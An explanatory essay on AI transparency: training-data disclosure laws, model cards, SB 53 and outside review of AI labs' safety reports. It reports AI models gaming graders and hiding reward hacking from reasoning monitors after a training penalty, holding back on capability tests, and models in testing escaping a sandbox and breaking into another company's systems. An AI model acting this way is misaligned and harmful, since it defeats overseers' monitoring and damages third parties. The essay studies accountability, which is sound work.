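In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) identify three fallacies in rules of this kind. They call the first a specification gap, meaning that the required disclosures would not achieve the stated aim even if companies made them perfectly. For example, even an A+ summary would not tell a newspaper whether a company trained on its articles. The newspaper would need what the group calls membership access, the ability to submit a document and get a yes or no. No current policy requires this.

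The second is an enforcement gap, where companies must disclose information but there is no means of ensuring that it is accurate. Shen and colleagues take their example from American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

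Training-data disclosures are harder to verify than vitamin labels. A model can retain a text without ever reproducing it, and can sometimes produce a passage word for word that was not in its training data. Testing the model directly, the strongest kind of check, is therefore of little use here, and an inspector would need the data itself.

The third gap is that disclosure may not change what companies do. If every good model is trained on most of the internet, customers who dislike that have no good alternative. Companies may also disclose too much. After American law made sesame a labelled allergen, more foods listed it, because a producer was less likely to be punished for listing it needlessly than for leaving it out. An AI company could similarly name thousands of sources in no useful order. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) adds that a list of contents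 leaves out the practices and reasoning that shaped the system.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has all three gaps and no template. It took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including sources, copyright status and personal information. Lobbying weakened the bill by changing the required "description" to a "high-level summary" and exact counts of data points to ranges. No agency is responsible for enforcing the law. The state's Attorney General could probably sue under general consumer law for up to $2,500 per violation, but a frank disclosure might expose the company to a much larger copyright claim.

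The large companies mostly complied. OpenAI posted a short document saying that it uses public data, data from partners, data from users and staff, and synthetic data. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube, but acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judged none of the three specific enough to protect anyone's data or to change how companies train their models. Nobody has graded these documents on the scale that Blankvoort and colleagues use, but EU officials can at least identify blank sections in a company's template, while California has no template to check.

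xAI sued instead. It argued that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will, and that only its competitors would benefit. A federal judge declined to block the law while the case continues. xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision on 18 November, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

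## What do AI model cards tell a reader about safety?

Unlike the EU's training-data summaries, model cards have no common template, so researchers who want to compare them have had to write their own checklists.

### The Transparency Index

The best-known checklist is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into a company's main model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in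 the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall reflects a real decline in disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with its documents on Gemini 2.5. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

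But the researchers had also changed the index. They kept only nine of the old indicators, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, often to a stricter standard. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

The set of companies scored also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored four companies for the first time, at 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, which removes roughly half of the fall from 2024, although five companies from 2024 had also dropped out. Only 30% of the companies contacted wrote their own reports for the index, compared with 74% the year before. Companies can use these reports to publish information for the first time.

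Individual companies' scores are a better guide to their conduct than the averages. Under the new list, Amazon's score fell by two points and Anthropic's by five, but Meta's fell by 29 and Mistral's by 37, so the stricter criteria probably explain only part of the two larger falls. Small gaps between companies are less informative, because the team sent each company its provisional score and invited corrections, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. A company ten points behind another may simply have responded less to the team.

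The index checks whether disclosures are complete but doesn't test whether they are true. Two team members independently compared each company's disclosures with the definition of each indicator, and they agreed 89.4% of the time. A false figure would earn the point as easily as a true one, as with the grades for the EU's data summaries. A company can even earn a point by stating that it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it. The check is still much more demanding than an official ticking boxes. For example, a company gets the points for reproducible tests only if it publishes the code and prompts.

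Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

### 97 names for the same section

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels, information about evaluation under 52, and information about licences under eight. A reader comparing two models on safety first has to work out which sections correspond.

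Mamirov and colleagues drew up a checklist that gives extra weight to safety and had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models against it. A majority vote decided whether the documentation covered each item in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Together, the 50 models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148 of a possible 200), hallucinations, meaning confident false statements (124), and tests for child safety (116). Each of these items is worth four points per model.

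The weights exaggerate the contrast with other subjects, because an item worth one point can never lose more than 50. But the 100 Hugging Face cards show the same pattern without weights. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and performance scores, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially.

The two checklists gave xAI very different scores, 14 out of 100 on the Index and about 80% on the Atlas. Much of the difference comes from the choice of questions. A third of the Index concerns data, computing power and other inputs, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing, while the Atlas gives 45% of its marks to safety tests and critical risks. The Index also scored Grok 3, while the Atlas scored later models, so xAI's disclosures may have improved in between. A reader who sees only one of the scores cannot tell from it how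 much the result depends on the questions chosen or the models scored.

### Longer records, and the effect of adding a card

The Atlas follows the method of *What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study of about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers filled in the training section most reliably and neglected the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact.

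Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none. They found a moderate association between the new cards and more weekly downloads. This is some evidence that users notice cards, but it isn't evidence about safety, because clearer installation instructions could also have increased downloads.

By January 2026, having a model card no longer distinguished popular models from one another. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that 498 had a card. About three-quarters of the 500 had fields about safety, but these often relied on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", which is true of every language model, and didn't describe what had been tested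 or how the model had failed.

The amount of safety content in a model card depended mostly on who published it. Meta and Google used many safety terms, while Alibaba's Qwen team used few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in safety content. Users apparently don't favor models with fuller documentation, or the effect is too small to show up in the figures.

### Sorting the statements

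A completeness score treats all statements on a subject alike. A reader deciding what to believe has to ask who could discover that a given statement by the developer was false. Three recent documents provide examples. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which serves as a system card, followed in October. Google published a blog post with it, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

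| Statement | Published by | Who could show that it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 has safeguards that prevent "certain tasks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity | Anthropic | Anyone with an account, up to a point |
| Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it | Dragan and Popa | Outsiders who build similar tests, up to a point |
| Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning | Dragan and Popa | Staff now, and perhaps outsiders later |
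| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model | Anthropic | Staff |
| AI has brought "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research | Google | Staff, if they agree on what "significant" means |
| In AI research, "humans remain involved" | Google | Nobody, as long as Google has researchers |

Outsiders can test the first two statements, though not conclusively. If somebody persuades Fable 5.1 to help with a dangerous experiment, Anthropic could reply that the experiment was not one of the "certain tasks". The more precisely a card lists the tasks, the harder it is to make that reply. If an outsider built a different trap for Argon and saw the model sabotage a monitor, they would have learned something important, but Google's own result could still be true.

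The third statement commits Google to a practice. Frontier AI frameworks contain similar promises, and whether developers keep them is now disputed. Readers can't confirm the statement today, but if Google changes the practice, it will have to revise the statement or leave a false one in public.

The last statement is boilerplate, but it is half of a heading. The other half acknowledges that AI is automating parts of the work, and about three pages of discussion follow.

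The fourth and fifth are fairly specific and they matter, but only people inside the company can check them. The same is true of most numbers in a system card, including any result like the hypothetical 97% refusal rate on 400 requests. For these, a reader has to rely on whatever deters the company from lying.

A company's safety statement is easier to challenge if it names the outside tester, because an unnamed tester can't contradict the company. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, records that Google credited "external raters" with helping to probe its Gemini app for weaknesses but did not say who they were. Google's Argon report has separate passages on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

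### Is there enough method to interpret the numbers?

Even a true number can be useless if the reader doesn't know how it was measured. A model that refuses 97% of 400 harmful requests answers 12 of them. If each attempt by an attacker has an independent 3% chance of success, the attacker has a 78% chance of getting at least one answer in 50 attempts. A 97% refusal rate could therefore mean strong protection against people who ask once but weak protection against people who persist. A reader needs to know whether the testers tried again after a refusal, who wrote the requests, and whether the developer had already used the same requests to train the model to refuse.

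Wan and colleagues found that companies test their main models extensively but reveal little about their methods, rarely provide enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only sometimes give outside evaluators access before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

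A developer can get a reassuringly low score on a test for dangerous abilities by making little effort to draw the ability out, or because the model recognises the test and holds back. Google's Argon report discusses both problems in its assessments. Readers also need a comparison, because a model answering 40% of hard questions about viruses correctly means little unless they know how often experts do.

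In 2025, developers varied widely in how much detail they published about their safety tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven of them had published. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 reported more than ten evaluations for biological and chemical weapons over 16 pages, alongside results for humans and other models. One was a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. Google's documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave moderate detail. DeepSeek had published nothing on the subject for its R1 model.

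Google first published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, weeks after the model's release. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted a governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". It would have passed a check for whether a card existed. The report on Argon, published 18 months later, is more than 90 pages long.

A long model card can still leave its safety claims unsupported. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, proposes that an outside reader should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader sees the company's judgement but can't reproduce the reasoning behind it. For example, a card might report that a model scored 60% on a test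 of laboratory knowledge and conclude that the risk is acceptable. That conclusion doesn't follow unless the card also explains why 60% is low enough.

A model card also can't report results from tests that don't exist yet. Developers and outside monitors rely on a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, which is harder when the model can control what it writes there. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test came later.

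### Admissions against interest

Courts in many countries give more weight to a statement that damages the person making it, on the theory that people seldom invent such things. The same reasoning applies to safety documents, and Google's report on Argon contains a good example of such a statement.

In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. A model that loses points for writing about a shortcut can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

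According to the passage Cheng quotes from the report, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words associated with it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

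A reader can be nearly certain that this accident happened, without anyone outside Google having to verify the account. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one in five developers that had such an accident would publish it, and that one in a thousand developers without one would make one up. The likelihood ratio would be 200, far higher than a form-only check could provide.

Google's admission makes readers certain only about the accident itself. It hardly helps them judge whether Google trains its models more safely than its rivals do. A careless developer may have more accidents of this kind, but a careful one is more likely to notice them. Rivals that have reported nothing similar may have had no such accident, never looked for one, or found one and not reported it.

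Google also risked fairly little by making this admission. The run was small and, according to the report, "not part of any production model", so no customer used the result. The episode supports a policy that Google already had, and it reads partly as a research finding for which the company can take credit. Dragan and Popa make a riskier admission about Argon itself, which they acknowledge tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. A customer might reasonably want to know how often this happened.

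Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and added a list of changes two days later. Most were trivial, such as correcting a model's name on some figures, but one was more substantial. Anthropic had changed a safeguard after describing it in the card, so it rewrote the description to say that the safeguard now hands requests to one of its Opus models, and it removed a footnote about the earlier version. A list like this saves readers some of the work of comparing versions, if they trust the company to list everything.

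### Do fuller cards go with safer models?

The Index, the Atlas and the survey by Chae and colleagues measure only documentation. None of them tested whether the models with the fullest documents were harder to misuse or less likely to misbehave. The outcome Liang and colleagues measured was downloads. So this research doesn't support treating a high completeness score as a sign of a safe model.

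To answer the question, outsiders would need to run the same safety tests on many models and compare the results with the completeness of the cards. The comparison could still easily mislead, because the most capable models have the most dangers to report, while a small model that can't help anyone build a weapon needs no long chapter on weapons. Fuller cards might therefore accompany more dangerous models, even if writing the card made each developer more careful. IBM's record score could also mislead. Its models are far less capable than those of Anthropic or OpenAI, and it earned many of its points by disclosing training data and computing power, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

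A fairer study would follow the same developers over time or compare models of similar ability. It would probably show a modest positive relationship between disclosure and safety, because a developer has to test for a danger before it can report the results in detail. This is a guess, and it applies to detailed results rather than to the number of headings.

### Commitment, reflection and safetywashing

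Defenders of model cards can argue that a card is useful even if few readers can check it. If a developer writes that its model is unsuitable for some purpose, its sales staff will find it harder to promise the opposite, and a customer who suffers harm can cite the statement. Filling in a card can also prompt reflection, as the EU's reporting directive seems to have done. For example, someone filling in the line on child safety may discover that nobody ran those tests.

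Some evidence supports a weaker version of this argument. When the index team asked for reports in 2024, companies each published new information on about 17 indicators on average, and some set up internal procedures for disclosure. The request clearly changed what companies published, but it is unknown whether it changed how they built models.

Cards can also help companies that build products with the models. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), who work at the software company Red Hat, write in *Blueprints of Trust* that the section on limitations and known biases is perhaps the most useful to these companies. If a bank learns from a card that a model's knowledge stops at a certain date, it can have an employee check any answer about recent events. Companies can use this information without trusting the developer much, because disclosing a limitation goes slightly against the developer's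 interest.

The opposing charge is "safetywashing", a term modelled on greenwashing, which means presenting something as progress on safety when it isn't. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability and with the computing power used to train it. A developer can therefore accurately report higher safety scores for a new model, and appear to have worked on safety, when it has only made the model more capable. A reader can partly guard against this by looking for results that don't automatically improve with ability, such as how often the model resists determined attackers.

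A looser version of the charge applies to the whole document. The card for Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Most people will never open it, and some of them may find its length reassuring, much as GRI's letter grades may have reassured readers of sustainability reports.

The charge that developers publish model cards for the sake of appearances is fair for cards that say only that a model "may generate harmful content". It is much weaker against a card that describes how the company's own training went wrong, because a developer interested only in appearances would have left that out. Long system cards usually contain both kinds of passage, sometimes on the same page, so it makes more sense to apply the charge to particular statements than to whole cards. Proving it would also require evidence of the developer's intentions, such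 as internal emails.

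## What have outsiders been able to do with published AI safety commitments?

A model card mostly describes a model, so critics can usually complain only about what it leaves out. A frontier AI framework contains promises, and since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to keep theirs. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that under SB 53 companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims. In the law's first year, though, non-profit organisations and journalists did most of the checking that the public could see.

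### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier AI framework. In effect, OpenAI judged that the model could help someone do serious damage by hacking. Within about a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release had broken the framework and therefore California law.

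Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model. OpenAI had written in the model's safety report that it needs them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

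OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company writes its own plan, may change it, and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

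The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December, no lawsuit or penalty appears to have followed, so nobody with authority has decided which reading of the framework is right.

The Midas Project checked whether two public OpenAI documents were consistent, which required no access to the model, the test logs or OpenAI's staff. The check worked because the framework attached a specific consequence to a specific rating, and because OpenAI itself announced the rating. If the framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards for riskier models", there would have been nothing to compare. If OpenAI had rated the model one level lower, the Midas Project would have needed its own tests to show that the rating was wrong. A developer can therefore avoid such complaints by writing a vaguer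 framework or giving its next model a lower rating.

Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, which a year earlier would have brought bad publicity. The law's good-faith exception may not help a developer accused of this, because it covers false statements, and the main allegation against OpenAI was that it had not done what it promised.

But outsiders could not tell from the comparison what OpenAI meant when it wrote the framework. Drafts and internal emails might show that, and the Attorney General could ask for those, but a watchdog can't. The timing of OpenAI's explanation looks suspicious but is weak evidence. The narrower reading appeared in the safety report of the first model that needed it, but a company that had always intended that reading would have had little reason to notice the ambiguity until a model reached the "high" category.

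The comparison also could not show whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work on its own for long periods. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, and has said it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Even an outsider with full access to GPT-5.3-Codex might not have settled the question, because nobody has agreed on how much autonomy should trigger the safeguards.

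### Incidents that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had gained unauthorised access to the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar intrusions.

SB 53 did not require any of the three companies to report these incidents. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an incident counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The law sets the bar for catastrophic damage at $1 billion, so a break-in that cost its victim $900 million and hurt nobody would not count. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. *California's first AI safety law didn't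 cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state agreed the Hugging Face incident fell below the reporting threshold.

Legislators had deliberately narrowed the duty. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill listed the changes, which included limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. The harm requirement spares officials many minor reports, but it also excludes near misses in those categories, which a regulator would want to know about before anyone gets hurt.

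Even a compulsory report would have gone to the state office, not the public. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, which would make officials the main readers of incident reports. But KQED points out that California already treats ordinary hacking differently, requiring companies to disclose data breaches.

According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would also have made developers publish their risk assessments for models they use internally. Under the final law, they instead send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The models in the July Hugging Face incident were in internal testing, so an outsider would probably have looked for a warning in these summaries.

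The public had to rely on the press and on what the companies and the victim chose to say. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It had detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI then named one of the models involved and said another was a more capable one it had not yet released. The day before, it had disclosed that a different unreleased model had got out of its test environment.

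Voluntary disclosure left gaps. That same week, KQED listed companies that had revealed nothing similar, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and warned that their silence did not mean nothing had happened. Meta disclosed its own intrusion within days. In September, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI to a May incident that had not previously been public and involved a German website. As in Dye's model, readers of these announcements can't tell whether a company is hiding an incident, had none, or never looked for one.

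### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI had opposed an earlier, tougher bill, also by State Senator Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and it did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law.

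OpenAI wanted the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" would bring near misses under the law. But because the definition requires a third party, it might not cover the unreleased model that got out of OpenAI's own test environment.

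Calvin found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. The Next Web also reports a more cynical view from Business Insider's Pranav Dixit, that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Both views could be right. OpenAI gave up little by making the request, since the incident was already public and the legislature was in the last days of its session.

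The amendment does not appear to have passed. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. In November Ziosi still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to ensure, so the gap was probably still open.

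Attorneys general in other states also sought answers from OpenAI. In an early August letter, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and others wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The group consisted of 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. It is unclear whether OpenAI has answered. These states can't sue under SB 53 and would have to rely on their own laws. The EU's AI Office, which has stronger powers, has asked about the same incidents but keeps the answers private.

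### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report in August 2026 on the dangers of its own models. One section covers the risk that AI will automate AI research, which could make the technology advance too fast for anyone to manage. Anthropic rated this risk "low" and wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets that threshold when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, provided AI is plausibly the cause.

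METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, read a private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

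Someone with only the public report could have got surprisingly close to this by reading it as sceptically as Grossman's buyers read a label. A company whose research had sped up by a factor of 1.4 would have preferred to write "less than 1.5", so "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests a number just under 2. But a company at 1.4 might also have mentioned 2 because that is its own threshold.

The public report contained other hints. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) picked out the statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. An early reader noted in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic held to its "low" rating with less conviction than before, and that its best tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to show further progress. A careful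 reader should therefore have been quite unsure about the speed-up and leaned towards the high end.

A reader could not have known about the remark in the private version or how well the unreleased models performed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results from the public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included.

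METR published its own estimate separately, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks on the project, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

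These figures don't prove that the sentence in the August report was false. METR measured how fast the models were improving, up to October, compared with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared its summer research with the same work done without AI. METR's estimate from benchmark scores also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic knew its figure was close to 2 and might be above it, but left that out of the public version of the sentence. SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones, but a company that wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" with an estimate just below 2 would have a good case that it acted in good faith.

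An earlier review by METR shows that access can help in less dramatic ways. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of the same section in Anthropic's February report, which had called the risk "very low". METR concluded that the evidence in the section did not support this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, supported that conclusion. Anyone could have objected to the small survey, but METR probably had to see the responses to find the miscounted answer.

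Anthropic decided what METR could publish. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the November assessment, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it access in future. For an October review of another section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

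Readers of METR's work still have to rely on trust, but METR is easier to trust than Anthropic. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it has less reason than Anthropic to make the company look safe. It could also tell readers when a redaction affected its conclusions, so they at least know where evidence is missing. Anthropic invited METR in without being required to, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the company credit for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, assuming it hasn't left out the worst.

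In early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, according to Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment. In the amended filing later that month, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. METR's findings came out between the two statements, but Anthropic did not give them as its reason, so it is hard to say whether they influenced the amendment.

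### Comparing old promises with new ones

Outsiders can also compare a framework with its earlier versions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, does this as part of its AI Safety Index, which grades nine leading companies twice a year. According to KQED, the latest edition as of July found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Meanwhile, the companies were publicly suggesting that they were open to pausing.

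In the earlier invented example, a weakened promise cut a reader's confidence that a developer was adequate from 60% to 20%, because adequate developers seldom weakened their promises. But four of the biggest companies made much the same change, so it can't be a rare sign of trouble at one of them. If 70% of adequate developers and 90% of inadequate ones would make it, confidence falls only to 54%. The four changes are more useful as evidence about the industry, since a reader who had counted on these companies to pause should now count on it less.

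The edits could have several causes, and readers can't tell which from the text alone. A company may be behind on its protections. It may also have decided that it can't stop while its rivals carry on. One Google DeepMind employee, quoted by The Next Web, doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. SB 53 requires companies to justify such changes, which helps a little, although nobody checks whether the justification is the real reason.

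A weaker promise also doesn't always mean weaker conduct. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that training was still on hold in late August. Someone who had read only the changes to its commitments would not have predicted this. OpenAI is also rewriting its safety rules because of its models' behaviour, so outsiders will have another pair of versions to compare.

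Outsiders will need to read more than the frameworks. OpenAI gave a narrower reading of its rule on cybersecurity safeguards in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, and someone who compared only successive versions of the Preparedness Framework would have missed it.

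## Who reads disclosures, and what do they do with them?

The Midas Project and METR read safety documents closely because that is their job. Most other possible readers have a decision to make, and a document helps them only if it could change that decision. The table gives an example for each.

| Reader | A decision the document could change | What the reader would need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Which chatbot to let a child use, or whether to support a stricter law | A short result to compare across developers |
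| Company that buys or builds on a model | Which model to use, and which answers a person should check | Failure rates on similar tasks |
| Investor or insurer | What to pay for shares, or what premium to charge | Evidence of how often failures happen and what they cost |
| Regulator | Which developer to question first | A gap, a contradiction or an admission |
| Journalist or watchdog | Whether to run a story or file a complaint | A promise specific enough to break |
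| Rival developer | Whether to copy a safeguard | Enough detail to repeat the work |

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure laws have failed to inform people or improve their decisions. They blame the politics that produce the laws, the incentives of the companies that write the documents, and the limits of what readers can use. After they expanded the article into a book, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

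The argument is strong when the document is an AI system card and the reader is an ordinary user. Few people will read 200 pages before asking a chatbot for a recipe, and they would gain little if they did. A borrower who reads the fine print on a mortgage can pick another lender, but switching to a more careful AI developer doesn't protect a user from a weapon that a stranger builds with a careless developer's model. For catastrophic risks, the useful decisions the public can make are mostly political.

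The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that the book overreaches and ignores many cases where disclosure seems to work. *Full Disclosure*, by Fung, Graham and Weil, compares 18 policies, including nutrition labels, school report cards and car rollover ratings, and finds that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive. In their account, a policy works when people use the information in a decision they already make, and companies then respond to the change in people's choices. For example, a car buyer who is already comparing prices can quickly take in a star rating, and if enough buyers use the ratings, carmakers have a reason to build more stable cars.

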